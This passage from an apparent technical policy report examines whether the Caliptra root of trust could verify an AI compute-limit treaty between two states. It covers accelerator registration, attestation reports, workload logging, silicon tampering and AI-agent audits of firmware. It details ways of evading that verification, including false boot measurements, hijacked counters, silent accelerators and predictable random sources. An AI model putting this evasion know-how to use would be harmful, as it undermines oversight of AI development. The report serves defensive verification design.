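| 3 | Tenant, such as a cloud customer | Yes, with the tenant's authorisation |

A's authority could use the owner slot and B's the tenant slot. Each country would then check reports against a root key it controls. A false certificate from B's authority would fool only verifiers who trusted B alone, so the treaty could require certificates from both authorities before a report counted as evidence.

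Alternatively, the states could jointly run one authority and split its signing key between them, as with the owner's firmware-signing key. Outsiders would then have a single root to check, but either country could refuse to certify replacement accelerators. Two separate authorities have the same drawback if the treaty requires certificates from both, but they are easier to set up and need no shared key.

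Whichever they chose, the LDevID is the best key to certify. If the authorities certified the FMC's key, any change to the FMC or the security settings would make the certificate useless until A reversed it. That could help alert the authorities to changes, but they would also have to certify 10,000 accelerators again after legitimate ones.

The draft standard's section on issuing certificates is little more than a note to add details, and cancelling certificates is out of the draft's scope.

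### Registering 10,000 accelerators

A joint registration at delivery might work as follows:

1. The vendor sends both countries the list of IDevID certificates.
2. Staff from both countries connect each accelerator by cable to two test computers, one from each country, in a room with no outside network.
3. Each computer sends a random number and checks the report, including the firmware and security settings, against the vendor's list.
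4. The staff burn one slot of field entropy and restart the chip.
5. Each computer requests a signed envelope for the new LDevID and compares the key with the one the other computer received.
6. Both authorities certify the LDevID, and both countries add it to the register beside the accelerator's serial number.

At ten minutes per accelerator, 20 test benches would need about 83 hours for the whole order. The register would take up about 27 megabytes, because it would hold 10,000 pairs of ECDSA and ML-DSA public keys at 2,688 bytes per pair. Each country would keep a copy, and the two countries could compare hashes of their copies. Both countries should have to sign every addition or removal. Otherwise B could remove an accelerator and accuse A of using unregistered hardware.

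With the register in place, the verifier accepts a report only if its chain includes a listed LDevID. This rules out reports made with an old copy of a UDS, which leads to the wrong LDevID, or with a false certificate, which leads to an unlisted one. The register also stops A from using an honest accelerator to answer for a dishonest one, because the answer would carry the wrong identity.

A could still burn the second slot without telling B. The accelerator would then have an unregistered LDevID, and B would reject its reports. A would gain only an excuse for why the accelerator can't report, so the treaty should treat this accelerator like any other that has stopped reporting.

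### Which forgeries are left

B might still want to forge evidence against A. A could easily guard against this, without relying on Caliptra, by signing every report as it leaves A's site with a key that only A holds. If reports without this signature did not count under the treaty, B could not invent a violation even with a full set of device secrets. A might refuse to sign an incriminating report, but it can already refuse to deliver one, so B would lose very little.

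False evidence of compliance is harder to rule out, and it is what the country holding the chips would want. To produce it for its own accelerators, A would have to deceive B's staff during registration or later extract both the UDS and the field entropy from a chip by physical attack. Stealing the vendor's records would not be enough. But A alone should not be able to choose the field entropy. If a vendor's design burned A's value without mixing in randomness from the chip, A would know the field entropy from the start and would need only the UDS, which it might steal from the vendor. B should therefore review the code that burns the fuses, which can run on the manufacturer control unit, before registration.

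B's own accelerators are the hardest case, because B would control the vendor, the provisioning CA and the chips. If B knew a chip's secrets, another computer could send A reports that pass every check while the accelerator ran something else. Joint registration is A's main defence, and it works only if B cannot predict the field entropy.

CHIPS Alliance publishes the digital part of the random number generator, but the physical noise source that feeds it comes from outside the design. The ROM tests the noise in two ways. By default, one test fails if the same bit appears 41 times in a row, and the other fails if ones make up too large or too small a share of a sample. These tests can detect a broken source, but a vendor could build one that passes both by encrypting a counter with a key known to B. The output would look random, and B could calculate every bit. B could also calculate a UDS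 seed generated on the chip, since it would come from the same generator.

A could protect itself by adding its own random value during registration, as the main specification envisages. B would not know this value, even if it could predict the chip's contribution. This would require a version of the fuse-burning command that accepts an outside value, and A would have to be sure that the firmware handling the value did not leak it. Without such a command, the third condition holds for B's accelerators only if A can examine the noise source in the finished chip.

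## What the report says, and does not say, about an AI accelerator

Suppose B receives a report from one of A's accelerators in which the identity key is on the joint register, the signature is new, and every measurement matches its reference value. B now has good evidence about the chip and its firmware, but none about what the chip is computing. Caliptra alone therefore cannot meet the fourth condition for a neutral base, which is that the report covers what the agreement limits.

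B has to establish four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Does Caliptra supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| This chip is genuine | A report signed under a registered identity key | Yes |
| It booted this firmware | Measurements that match reviewed reference values | Yes for Caliptra's firmware; for F, it depends on the mode |
| It is running this workload | A record of the programs and models on the chip | No |
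| The workload obeys the agreement | That record, and a way to compare it with the rules | No |

### False measurements in passive mode

In passive mode, Caliptra has to accept the hashes that the SoC's boot code sends it. The mailbox command that CHIPS Alliance specifies for sending them carries a 48-byte hash, a short label and a version number, but not the firmware, so Caliptra has nothing to check the hash against.

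Malicious boot code could load an altered version of F and send Caliptra the hash of the genuine version, which both countries know. Caliptra would then sign a report that passes every check. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists no mitigation for this attack or for one in which an expert attacker changes a measurement on its way to Caliptra.

The attack is harder than it sounds, because each stage of firmware measures the next one before running it. If the SoC's ROM measures correctly, it records the true hash of the first replaceable code. B can check that reviewers have read that code and found that it measures the next stage correctly, and can repeat this check for each stage up to F. If a stage in the middle were written to record false hashes, an earlier stage that measures correctly would already have recorded that stage's own hash. The evidence therefore depends on the SoC's ROM, which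 nothing measures, and on the later stages having no exploitable bugs.

Passive mode can give B fairly good evidence about A's accelerators while giving A much weaker evidence about B's. A can't replace the ROM in chips it bought from B's vendor, so to cheat it would need to find a bug in the boot code or attack the chip physically. But the vendor could build B's own accelerators with a ROM that reports false measurements from the start.

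Boot code could also load something without submitting a measurement of it. This is a particular risk early in startup, because Caliptra accepts only eight measurements before its firmware loads. CHIPS Alliance requires the SoC to submit measurements of any security-sensitive code or settings from that period, such as clock settings and patches stored in fuses. A vendor with nine early pieces could hash two of them together to stay within the limit, but B could not then tell which of the two had changed. If the boot code left out the ninth, B would see eight plausible measurements and no sign of a problem.

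### What subsystem mode adds

The limit of eight also applies in subsystem mode, but there Caliptra computes most of the important hashes itself:

| Code | Who hashes it in passive mode | Who hashes it in subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's firmware | Caliptra | Caliptra |
| The first code outside Caliptra | Nobody | The control unit's ROM hashes itself |
| The SoC's management firmware | The SoC's boot code | Caliptra, directly from memory |
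| F | The SoC's boot code | Caliptra, from data that the control unit sends |

Caliptra also controls when the firmware it has hashed is released, but two gaps remain. The first is the control unit's ROM, which starts Caliptra and later submits a hash of itself. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, each chip company writes its own ROM, so a dishonest company could write one that submits the hash of a legitimate ROM instead.

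The second gap is that the copy of F that Caliptra hashes may differ from the copy that runs. CHIPS Alliance lets the control unit send an image to Caliptra's hashing circuit while writing it to its final location. Malicious control-unit firmware could send the genuine F for hashing and write an altered F to the accelerator's memory. B has some protection because Caliptra has already hashed the control unit's firmware without relying on that firmware. If reviewers have read the firmware and found that it sends and writes the same image, B can rely on the hash of F. The review has to cover the vendor's actual version, since CHIPS Alliance publishes this firmware as a reference for companies to extend.

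### How other firmware uses Caliptra's identity

F has no factory identity of its own, and Caliptra never releases its private keys. Other parts of the chip can still use those keys through a service called the DICE Protection Environment (DPE). In outline:

1. Boot code submits a measurement of F, and Caliptra stores it in a record called a context.
2. Caliptra certifies the reporting key and lists the stored measurements in the certificate.
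3. When other firmware needs a signature, it sends Caliptra the data to sign and receives the signature back.

CHIPS Alliance provides 32 contexts, two of which Caliptra uses itself. Only one caller on the chip may submit measurements through the simple command described above or obtain these certificates, and Caliptra's signed firmware specifies which one. B would want to review that caller's code especially closely.

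The chip and the verifier communicate over SPDM, a protocol that owners can also use to install certificates. Software called a responder handles the chip's side. It runs on one of the SoC's own processors in passive mode and on the control unit in subsystem mode. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices support, which show how a typical exchange works. The two sides agree on a version and algorithms, then the verifier requests the certificates, sends a random number as a challenge, and requests the measurements. NVIDIA's devices sign only with elliptic curves, so they lack Caliptra 2.x's protection against quantum computers.

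CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra a "signing oracle" for the responder, meaning that it signs whatever the responder gives it. The signature on an SPDM message therefore doesn't show that Caliptra has checked the contents. A malicious responder could write a false list of measurements and get a valid signature for it, but it could not change the measurements in the certificate, because Caliptra writes those. B should first use the certificate to confirm that the responder is a reviewed version, and only then rely on the rest of the message.

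### Attestation on current GPUs

NVIDIA and AMD already advertise attestation for their AI GPUs. NVIDIA says its attestation is meant to prove that a GPU is genuine and is running authentic NVIDIA firmware, which corresponds to the first two claims.

The GPU signs its measurements, and the driver (the software on the host computer that controls the GPU) passes them on. A verifier compares them with reference values from one NVIDIA service and checks the certificates with a second. The latest version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed results. They cover the certificates, the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, whether the random number is correct, and whether secure boot and debugging are on, but none describes the workload. The Open Compute Project requires less of a standard report, which must contain a random number, the debug state, a report format identifier,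 and the measurements.

In the developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user studying NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs reported loading a modified driver and still passing the check. Another participant explained that the GPU signs measurements of its built-in firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not of the driver. This explanation is not an official statement, but it fits the user's test. If F's logging code were in the driver, A could apparently remove it without changing the GPU's report, so F has to be part of the firmware that runs on the GPU.

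A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that turn off faulty memory channels. This changes the GPU's measurements, and attestation could then fail with drivers older than version r550.127.05. If A had 50 such GPUs, B might mistake the repairs for 50 violations, so both countries would need the vendor's repair records before accusing anyone.

AMD has published less detail about its AI GPUs. Its May 2025 datasheet for the MI350X mentions secure boot and says DICE identity and attestation verify the GPU's authenticity, but it does not list what the GPU measures. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* is more specific about the MA35D, a video-processing card that reports measurements of its firmware over SPDM. The reference values for that card come in a standard file format. B could not assume the MI350X works the same way.

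### From firmware to workload

Confidential computing is the closest existing technology to a report on the workload. The main processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that runs the customer's software, and signs a measurement of the software that the machine started with. Intel describes a system in which its own service verifies the virtual machine and NVIDIA's independently verifies the GPU. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

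A customer can make access to a model depend on such a result. In the example from NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the virtual machine contains an inference server, which runs a finished model for users. A key service releases the production keys only after someone has registered the hash of the machine's software image. If the model's owner has encrypted the model with those keys, only the approved software can decrypt it.

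This gives the model's owner control because the machine needs the owner's keys. In the running example, A owns the models, the software and the accelerators, so nobody can withhold a key from A. The agreement would instead have to make F reject work from any virtual machine whose software is not on an approved list.

An approved list might suit a chatbot service that runs the same software for weeks. It would work poorly for research, where engineers may change their training code several times a day and someone would have to review every version. Country A also wouldn't want Country B to read the code, so both would have to trust the reviewer.

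Even with a perfect list, the measurement would cover only the software that the machine started with. An approved training program could load a different model or dataset an hour later without changing the measurement.

### What F could record

F could instead observe the work directly and log either a count of arithmetic operations or hashes of model snapshots, as in Shavit's scheme.

Caliptra could protect this log from later changes. It has a command that extends one of its spare registers with any value. F could write a log entry every hour and extend a register with the entry's hash, while the log stayed on an ordinary disk. B would replay the log against a signed copy of the register, as it does for firmware. A could not delete an entry or lower a number once F had recorded it. If other firmware on the chip could use this command, it could add false entries but not remove F's. A cold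 restart would clear the register, so F should request a final signature before any planned shutdown. If the power were cut, B would have to treat the hours since the last signature as unverified.

F might still count incorrectly. The compute cores do most of the arithmetic, and they run programs that A supplies. F would probably run on a small management processor and rely on hardware counters or on the driver's description of each job. The counters are the better source because A controls the driver, but reviewers would have to confirm that they count every kind of operation.

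The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as an operation. AMD gives the MI350X a peak speed of about 2.3 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 9.2 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. If F counted only 16-bit operations, A could move some of its training to 4-bit numbers and stay under the limit. If F counted both equally, A would reach the limit four times as fast with 4-bit work at full speed as with 16-bit work, although each 4-bit operation is less precise.

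A correct total doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or running a finished one for users. F could look for signs of training, such as repeated updates to a model's weights, but A might disguise them. Cankaya's proposal to rerun selected work in a sealed facility would help, especially if F's log already contained hashes of the model from before and after a stretch of training. Any innocent version of the work that A invented afterwards would then have to produce the same hashes.

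### Bugs exploited after startup

Caliptra measures F when the chip loads it. If A later found a bug in F, A could send it a malformed command through the driver, take control of it while it is running, and reset the counter. The stored measurement would still be the one for F, and B's next request would produce a newly signed report containing that measurement.

Caliptra's most important secrets should survive such an attack. For those secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. But the hijacked F could keep adding entries to its log, and B could not tell them from genuine ones. Entries from before the attack would be safe, because A could not remove them from the register.

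A restart would clear A's code from memory, but A could use the same bug again. Only a corrected version of F would stop this, and everyone with a veto over firmware would have to sign it.

Random checks of F's code in memory could catch some attacks sooner. In subsystem mode, Caliptra has circuits that can read and hash memory elsewhere on the chip, which CHIPS Alliance uses to check new firmware. A vendor might be able to adapt them to recheck F while it is running. These checks would miss an attack that changed only the counter, because the counter's value is supposed to change. Keeping F small and simple would probably help more, because A would have fewer bugs to find.

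### Clusters and silent accelerators

Each report covers a single accelerator, but a large training run uses thousands. If the agreement limits a run to 10^25 operations, and A's 10,000 accelerators are as fast as the MI350X and work at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach the limit in about 13 days. Each accelerator would have done only 10^21 operations, and its counter would show the same number if it had spent those days on small unrelated jobs.

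F would therefore have to record which other accelerators it exchanged data with. B could then group the logs by job and add up the totals. B could also check the logs against each other. If accelerator 12 had recorded an exchange with accelerator 900, but accelerator 900 had no matching entry, B would know that something was wrong. An unregistered accelerator that joined the run would appear in its partners' logs as an unknown device.

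Some of the information for such a map already exists. One optional result in NVIDIA's list identifies a GPU's physical links to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs within a server or rack. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company's newest NVLink switch and several of its network cards can also report their firmware over SPDM. These reports could help B confirm how A wired the cluster but would not show what data passed through it.

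B also has to know how much of a single accelerator's package the report covers. The MI350X has eight compute dies (separate pieces of silicon). CHIPS Alliance allows designs in which a security controller on one die serves the others, so B would need evidence that the report included the firmware on every die.

Accelerators that never report are a more basic problem. NVIDIA presents attestation as a check before a GPU enters confidential-computing mode, so an operator that doesn't use this mode may never need to request a report. The time needed to reach 10^25 operations suggests how many silent accelerators B could tolerate:

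| Silent accelerators | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3.4 years |
| 1,000 | About four months |
| 10,000 | About 13 days |

At this limit, B could accept 100 faulty accelerators for a few weeks but not 1,000 for a whole season. A lower limit would allow fewer faulty accelerators or a shorter time. The figures also depend on A having no undeclared accelerators to combine with the silent ones.

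F could enforce reporting by refusing new work unless it had recently received a request signed by B, for example within the past day. A could not fake these requests without B's key, but B could shut down A's datacenter by not sending any. A might accept the rule if a neutral state could also sign requests, because then B could not stop the accelerators on its own.

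## Whether the code and the chip match the published design

The fifth condition for a neutral base is that both countries can check the code and the silicon against the public design. Each country can do most of the checking of Caliptra's own firmware with an ordinary computer. F is harder to check, because accelerator vendors rarely publish their firmware. The silicon is harder still, because nothing in a finished chip proves that its circuits match the published RTL. The two countries would have to trust the vendor or take some accelerators apart.

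### From source code to a hash

Reviewers read source code, but a chip runs and measures the machine code that a compiler produces from that source. Even if B's reviewers find nothing wrong with the published source of Caliptra's runtime, they still need to know that the machine code on A's accelerators came from it.

Reproducible builds solve most of this problem. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* defines them as builds that let anyone produce the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output. Red Hat (2026) points out that without reproducible builds, a company could publish a harmless list of a program's components while hiding malware in the program itself. With a reproducible build, any user can compile the source and compare the result with the published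 binary.

The Reproducible Builds project tests coreboot, open-source firmware for PCs, by building each image twice under slightly different conditions. It uses the same compiler both times, so the test would miss a back door in the compiler. A and B could compile the same clean source, get the same hash, and both end up with the back door. To guard against this, they could use an unrelated compiler to build the official compiler from its own source code. This would take some effort, because Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which has fewer independent compilers than an older language such as C.

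A mismatch can also be harmless. Dasharo, a PC firmware project, describes a rebuilt image whose hash differs from that of the released image only because the released image contains the vendor's signature. Caliptra avoids this problem by hashing the FMC and the runtime separately from the signatures.

### Hashes of Caliptra's releases

*Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026), a contribution to the project, added tables of hashes for every official release of Caliptra's ROM and firmware. For firmware, the tables give the SHA-384 hashes of the FMC and the runtime, which B needs to work out what an honest report should contain. For the ROM, they give a hash of the whole file. Each ROM comes in two variants, one of which prints log messages, and the two have different hashes.

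Most of the hashes in the tables come from files the project released, not from compiling its source code. The tool that generates the tables downloads these files and reads or calculates the hashes. It can also compile a release that has no finished file, such as ROM 1.0.3. Anyone compiling a release must use exactly the right revision of the source, because the ROM contains the revision's identifier. That suggests the project expects a rebuild to match, but A and B would want to confirm this by compiling every release they intend to approve. If one did not match, they would have to find out why before either signed it.

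CHIPS Alliance gives the RTL, the ROM and the replaceable firmware separate version numbers, so a treaty's list of approved versions would need to cover combinations of the three.

The ROM's hash is less useful to B than the others. No earlier code measures Caliptra's ROM, so B has no independent measurement to compare with the table. The genuine ROM contains a hash of itself, but a doctored ROM could contain the same value. B would have to examine the silicon to find out which ROM the chip contains.

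### Reference values for F

IETF (2026), a draft internet standard for publishing reference values, lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers. At present the manufacturer usually supplies the values, and they would include those for any doctored image it had approved. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes files in the draft standard's format for the company's network devices.

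NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers complete systems and includes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations, which is sensible for a company with thousands of customers. B would need another way to judge the measurements that vary, one of which might indicate an altered setting.

Even with a perfect list of hashes, B would not know what F does. Accelerator vendors usually release their firmware only as machine code, which is much harder to study than source code. The vendor could publish F's source, but it might fear helping competitors. Alternatively, reviewers from both countries could read the source at the vendor's site, compile it there on computers they had brought, and leave with only the hash. F would have to build reproducibly, or the two teams would get different hashes from the same source. The reviewers would also have to return for every update,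 including urgent ones.

A vendor might instead agree to publish only the part of F that logs. Caliptra can store a separate measurement for each piece of firmware, so B could recognise the open part. But the closed part might still be able to overwrite the log in memory or feed it false counts, unless the hardware kept the two parts separate. Reviewers would have to check that separation too.

### What the Caliptra name guarantees

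CHIPS Alliance releases the code under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including chip companies, change it. Its slides describe Caliptra as "extensible and customizable by integrators", though this presumably refers mainly to the manufacturer control unit.

The project discourages changes mainly through its trademark, which the founding companies control. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra. Many manufacturers combine this audit with a broader security review. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation*, an index of the project's documents, lists a trademark policy, an audit process and brand guidelines.

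The audit has a checklist, the *Caliptra Checklist and Evaluation Methodology*. Thales, which sells equipment for protecting keys, quotes one of the checklist's requirements, that the certificates for a chip's permanent identity follow set formats and use approved cryptography. A false certificate for a chip that doesn't exist could also meet this requirement.

An auditor can check a vendor's copy of the source code fairly easily. CHIPS Alliance's release tools calculate hashes of the RTL, so the auditor could hash the vendor's files and compare. Some differences would be legitimate, because CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* includes settings that each chip designer chooses, and the vendor's RTL may also contain the key that decrypts the device secrets. The vendor cannot publish that key, so outsiders could not reproduce the final source exactly.

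The trademark gives an ordinary vendor a commercial reason to follow the design, since it could lose the right to use the name and the customers who ask for it. But a vendor under secret orders from B's government could show the auditor files that match the published design and send different ones to the factory.

### What a security reviewer sees

The broader security review usually follows S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), a programme of the Open Compute Project (OCP). Vendors often refuse to show customers their source code, and customers end up paying for separate audits of the same product. *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* aims to reduce both problems by having vendors choose from a list of approved reviewers, who see the code and publish their findings.

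NCC Group, one of these reviewers, starts with the threat model, which describes who might attack the product and how. If the vendor already has one, the reviewers check that it is complete and fits the current design. The review ends with a short public report, and later reviews can be limited to what has changed. NCC Group says the framework assures customers only that a standard review took place.

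Caliptra went through such a review before its first full version. Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to examine the design in August and September 2023, and two consultants spent 30 person-days on it. They looked at whether anyone could silently drop a measurement, whether secrets stayed in memory after use, and whether a chip in debug mode could still produce certificates that led back to the vendor, all of which would interest B too. They found 26 vulnerabilities, including a high-risk flaw in the way the ROM checked firmware. The Caliptra team had fixed them all by 13 October.

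That is a good result for a month and a half of work, but the consultants reviewed only a design. Their findings apply to a finished accelerator only if the vendor used the corrected design and the factory built it faithfully.

Under S.A.F.E. the vendor also picks the reviewer from the approved list. For a treaty, A and B could each name a reviewer. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes a partial model. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German public research institute, has joined the OpenTitan project as a security testing partner and will test the design against physical and logical attacks. A state might trust such an institute more readily than a consultancy paid by its rival's companies.

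### How identical RTL can produce different chips

RTL describes what the circuits should do, but not where each transistor goes. Between the source code and a working accelerator, several companies make decisions that no reader of the RTL can see:

1. Design software translates the RTL into a list of logic gates.
2. Engineers and more software arrange the gates and wires into a layout. They add parts that RTL doesn't describe, such as fuses and the source of random noise.
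3. The factory makes masks from the layout. These are patterned plates that print the circuits onto silicon, layer by layer.
4. Another company may package and test the chips and load their first secrets.

CHIPS Alliance declares most of this out of scope, including analog parts, certification, and testing and initialisation after manufacture. These exclusions let many companies use one design in different factories, but they also leave many opportunities for tampering.

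| Stage | What a saboteur could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Gate list | Add gates that respond to a secret input | Software that checks whether the gates and the RTL are equivalent |
| Layout | Connect Caliptra so that it controls nothing | A review of the layout around the block |
| Masks | Alter circuits after the vendor has approved the layout | Microscope images of finished chips |
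| Silicon chemistry | Change how a transistor behaves without moving any wires | Very little, by Cankaya's account |
| Packaging and testing | Copy secrets or substitute chips | Inspectors at the site, or joint registration after delivery |

Two chips from the same RTL will normally look different under a microscope if different companies laid them out. A difference in appearance is not evidence of sabotage, so A could not simply compare its accelerators with another vendor's Caliptra chip.

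Testing a finished chip from the outside has limits too. CHIPS Alliance is expanding its open tests for individual circuits, including the encryption engine and the VeeR core. These tests are good at finding accidental mistakes in the RTL, but a saboteur can hide an added circuit from them by making it respond to only one input. If that input were a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion values a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

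### Taking accelerators apart

A laboratory can examine the circuits directly by removing the package, stripping away the chip one layer at a time, and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares the shapes in the images with the layout.

The laboratory therefore needs the layout, which the vendor normally keeps secret, and the factory's library of standard gates. Another check has to confirm that the layout matches the RTL, because the images can only show that the chip matches the layout, and the layout itself could have been sabotaged. Both countries would have to see these files, probably under strict rules about who could take what away.

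Without the layout, the laboratory could still compare chips with one another. If A's and B's accelerators were supposed to be the same product, a difference between them would need an explanation. The comparison would expose a special export version, but not a change the vendor had made to every chip.

Caliptra's small size makes it easier to image, but images of the block alone would not rule out Baker and colleagues' decoy, a root of trust that controls nothing. The laboratory would also have to trace the wires from Caliptra to the fuses, the control unit, the debug port and the processor that runs F, and in subsystem mode it would have to read the control unit's ROM. A large accelerator has hundreds of square millimetres of silicon, with some of the smallest features any factory can make, so imaging it and comparing the images with the design would be slow and error-prone.

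Imaging also destroys the chip. A would have to sacrifice a random sample and draw conclusions about the accelerators it kept. Suppose that *m* of 10,000 accelerators have altered circuits, A examines *n* of them, and the laboratory recognises an altered chip with probability *q*. For small samples, the chance of missing the sabotage completely is about

(1 − *qm*/10,000)^*n*

The table gives the number of chips A needs to sample for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip. The figures for the larger samples account for A never drawing the same chip twice.

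| Altered accelerators | Sample if imaging never misses | Sample if imaging misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 | About 590 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |

Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $30,000. At that price, a sample of 29 would cost $870,000 in accelerators alone, a sample of 294 about $8.8 million, and a sample of 2,600, a quarter of the order, about $78 million.

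The first two rows are more realistic than the last two for sabotage in a factory. Every chip printed with the same masks has the same circuits, so a saboteur who changed a mask would normally change thousands of accelerators at once. To alter only ten, the factory would have to modify finished chips one at a time or make a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced chip. A modest sample could therefore be informative, as long as A chose it after delivery. If the vendor knew in advance which chips A would examine, it could supply clean ones.

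The last column optimistically assumes that each examination is an independent chance to detect the change. If the method cannot detect a certain kind of change, such as altered chemistry in the silicon, examining more chips won't help.

To check B's own accelerators, A's laboratory would have to choose chips from B's datacenters and destroy them. B might object that the images would expose the vendor's most valuable designs. A joint laboratory could limit the examination to Caliptra and its connections, but B would then know which parts of the chip would always be hidden from A.

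### AI agents that audit the code

Because Caliptra is open source, anyone can look for flaws before a factory builds the chip. In May, Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for checking the security of chip designs, disclosed some results of its audit of Caliptra. The most detailed evidence comes from Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that MacDonald and colleagues tested on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, which is open-source firmware for chips that check the other components of a server.

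Ordinary bug-hunting tools often look for crashes, which doesn't work well for a root of trust because the worst bug may be a missing permission check that never crashes anything. Some strange-looking code is also deliberate. For example, OpenTitan checks certain values twice in case an attacker disrupts the processor during the first check. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a description, at most 90 lines long, of each project's likely attackers and trust boundaries.

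1. One agent studies the project and answers the other agents' questions about it.
2. An auditor agent examines each source file and suggests possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates.
4. A sceptical reviewer tries to reject each finding.
5. An agent writes a test that triggers the bug in the project's own simulator or test system. It may not alter the code under examination.
6. The reviewer inspects the test and makes a final decision.

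Three runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on Caliptra's runtime firmware produced 24 final findings, and MacDonald and colleagues counted all 24 as real. A single agent using the same model was right 67% to 79% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon was right in 10 of 12 sampled cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right in all three of its own.

The perfect score warrants some caution, because the experts often disagreed about what counts as a security bug. Two of Caliptra's maintainers agreed on only 51% of the findings they both labelled. One cared more about whether an attacker could use a flaw by itself, and the other more about missing precautions. Eighteen of the 24 were undisputed, and the other six counted as real only after MacDonald and colleagues settled a disagreement.

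In total, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown:

| Code | Findings labelled | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's runtime firmware, three models | 39 | 37 |
| Caliptra's control unit: ROM and communication code | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra's DPE code | 0 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage | 3 | 3 |
| OpenTitan's RTL | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's services | 11 | 10 |

There are fewer than 64 separate bugs, because MacDonald and colleagues did not remove duplicates among the 37 from different runs on the runtime firmware. The total also includes missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with a further ability, such as physical access to the chip.

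A second experiment tested how many bugs the agents miss. MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 295 changes that Caliptra's developers made after releasing version 2.1.0 of the firmware in March 2026, and identified 34 security bugs that the developers had since fixed. They ran Mjolnir on the March code, and it found 10 of the 34 with Flash and 17 with Argon, compared with 7 and 12 for the best single agent. With Flash, the auditors had found 18, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed 8 of them, including a way around secure boot.

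Repeated runs also gave different results. Five runs with Flash on the runtime firmware reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and five in exactly two. A formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed gives a total of about 45 or more. This estimate is rough, partly because experts did not check all 25, but it suggests that neither country should be very reassured by a clean scan.

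### Flaws that would have mattered to B

Several of the 34 known bugs affected functions that an agreement would depend on:

| Bug in the March 2026 code | Possible effect on an agreement |
|---|---|
| Caliptra could store a measurement supplied by its caller in place of the one it had verified | A false measurement of F could enter the report |
| The command for extending spare registers did not check the caller's privileges | Other firmware could add entries to F's log |
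| The measured security settings did not include subsystem mode | B could not confirm the mode from those measurements |
| Approval to unlock debugging was not tied to one device | An approval for one accelerator might help to unlock another |
| An attacker could change firmware between the check and its use | A could get unapproved firmware past secure boot |

Developers had fixed these five problems by late October, which is some evidence that the project takes its promises seriously. But a specification only describes what the code should do, and a treaty negotiator who had read nothing else would have been wrong on all five points in March.

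At least ten of the 34 bugs were in ROM code, including the missing mode setting and one part of the secure-boot bypass. Correcting the ROM code helps only chips that have not yet gone to the factory, although later firmware might reduce the damage in some older chips.

MacDonald and colleagues did not scan Caliptra's RTL, so the five confirmed RTL bugs were all in OpenTitan. They are withholding the details of all the new findings while developers work on fixes, in part because nobody can correct ROM or circuits in chips already in use. Meanwhile, a country could unknowingly own accelerators with a permanent flaw that the developers know about.

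### Whether publication helps the defender

An attacker can run the same search, because Mjolnir is open source. One run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost MacDonald and colleagues about $8 to $180, depending on the model. Mjolnir also produces working tests that would give an attacker a useful start. A needs only one bug that would let it run an altered F, and it has a strong reason to look for one.

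When developers fix a bug in public, anyone can read the change and work out how to attack chips that still run the old version. Only five of the 34 bugs had a published security advisory, so an operator who relied on advisories would have missed the other 29, which an attacker could have found by reading every change. If both countries must review an update before they sign it, A's accelerators could remain vulnerable for weeks after the fix becomes public.

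Defenders have an advantage before manufacture, because a bug caught then never reaches a chip. Three root-of-trust projects now run Mjolnir on proposed changes, and in four months it examined more than 800 of them. Keeping the code secret might stop some outside attackers from finding the remaining bugs, but it would not protect A from B, whose government could get the source from the vendor and search it for flaws while A could not. For two rival states, this imbalance is a stronger argument for publishing the code than the number of bugs that publication has helped to fix.

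The lead disappears once the chip is made, because its ROM and circuits can no longer change, while later and better models can keep searching them for bugs. Argon found 17 of the known bugs and Flash found 10, and an accelerator bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2029 or 2030. Before accepting a Caliptra version for a treaty, A and B should therefore agree on a period in which both search the final ROM and RTL with their best models. The vendor should not start production until that period ends.

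## Attacks by a party that holds the chip

Country A can take an accelerator to a laboratory and work on it for months without Country B knowing. Caliptra's engineers planned for attackers with physical access, but not for a government that owns the chips and is willing to open them. Caliptra alone does not meet the sixth condition for a neutral base, which is that the design withstands the state that holds the chip. Seals and surprise inspections could make it hard for Country A to break into hundreds of accelerators without leaving evidence, though they would not make a single accelerator much harder to break into.

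### Two threat models

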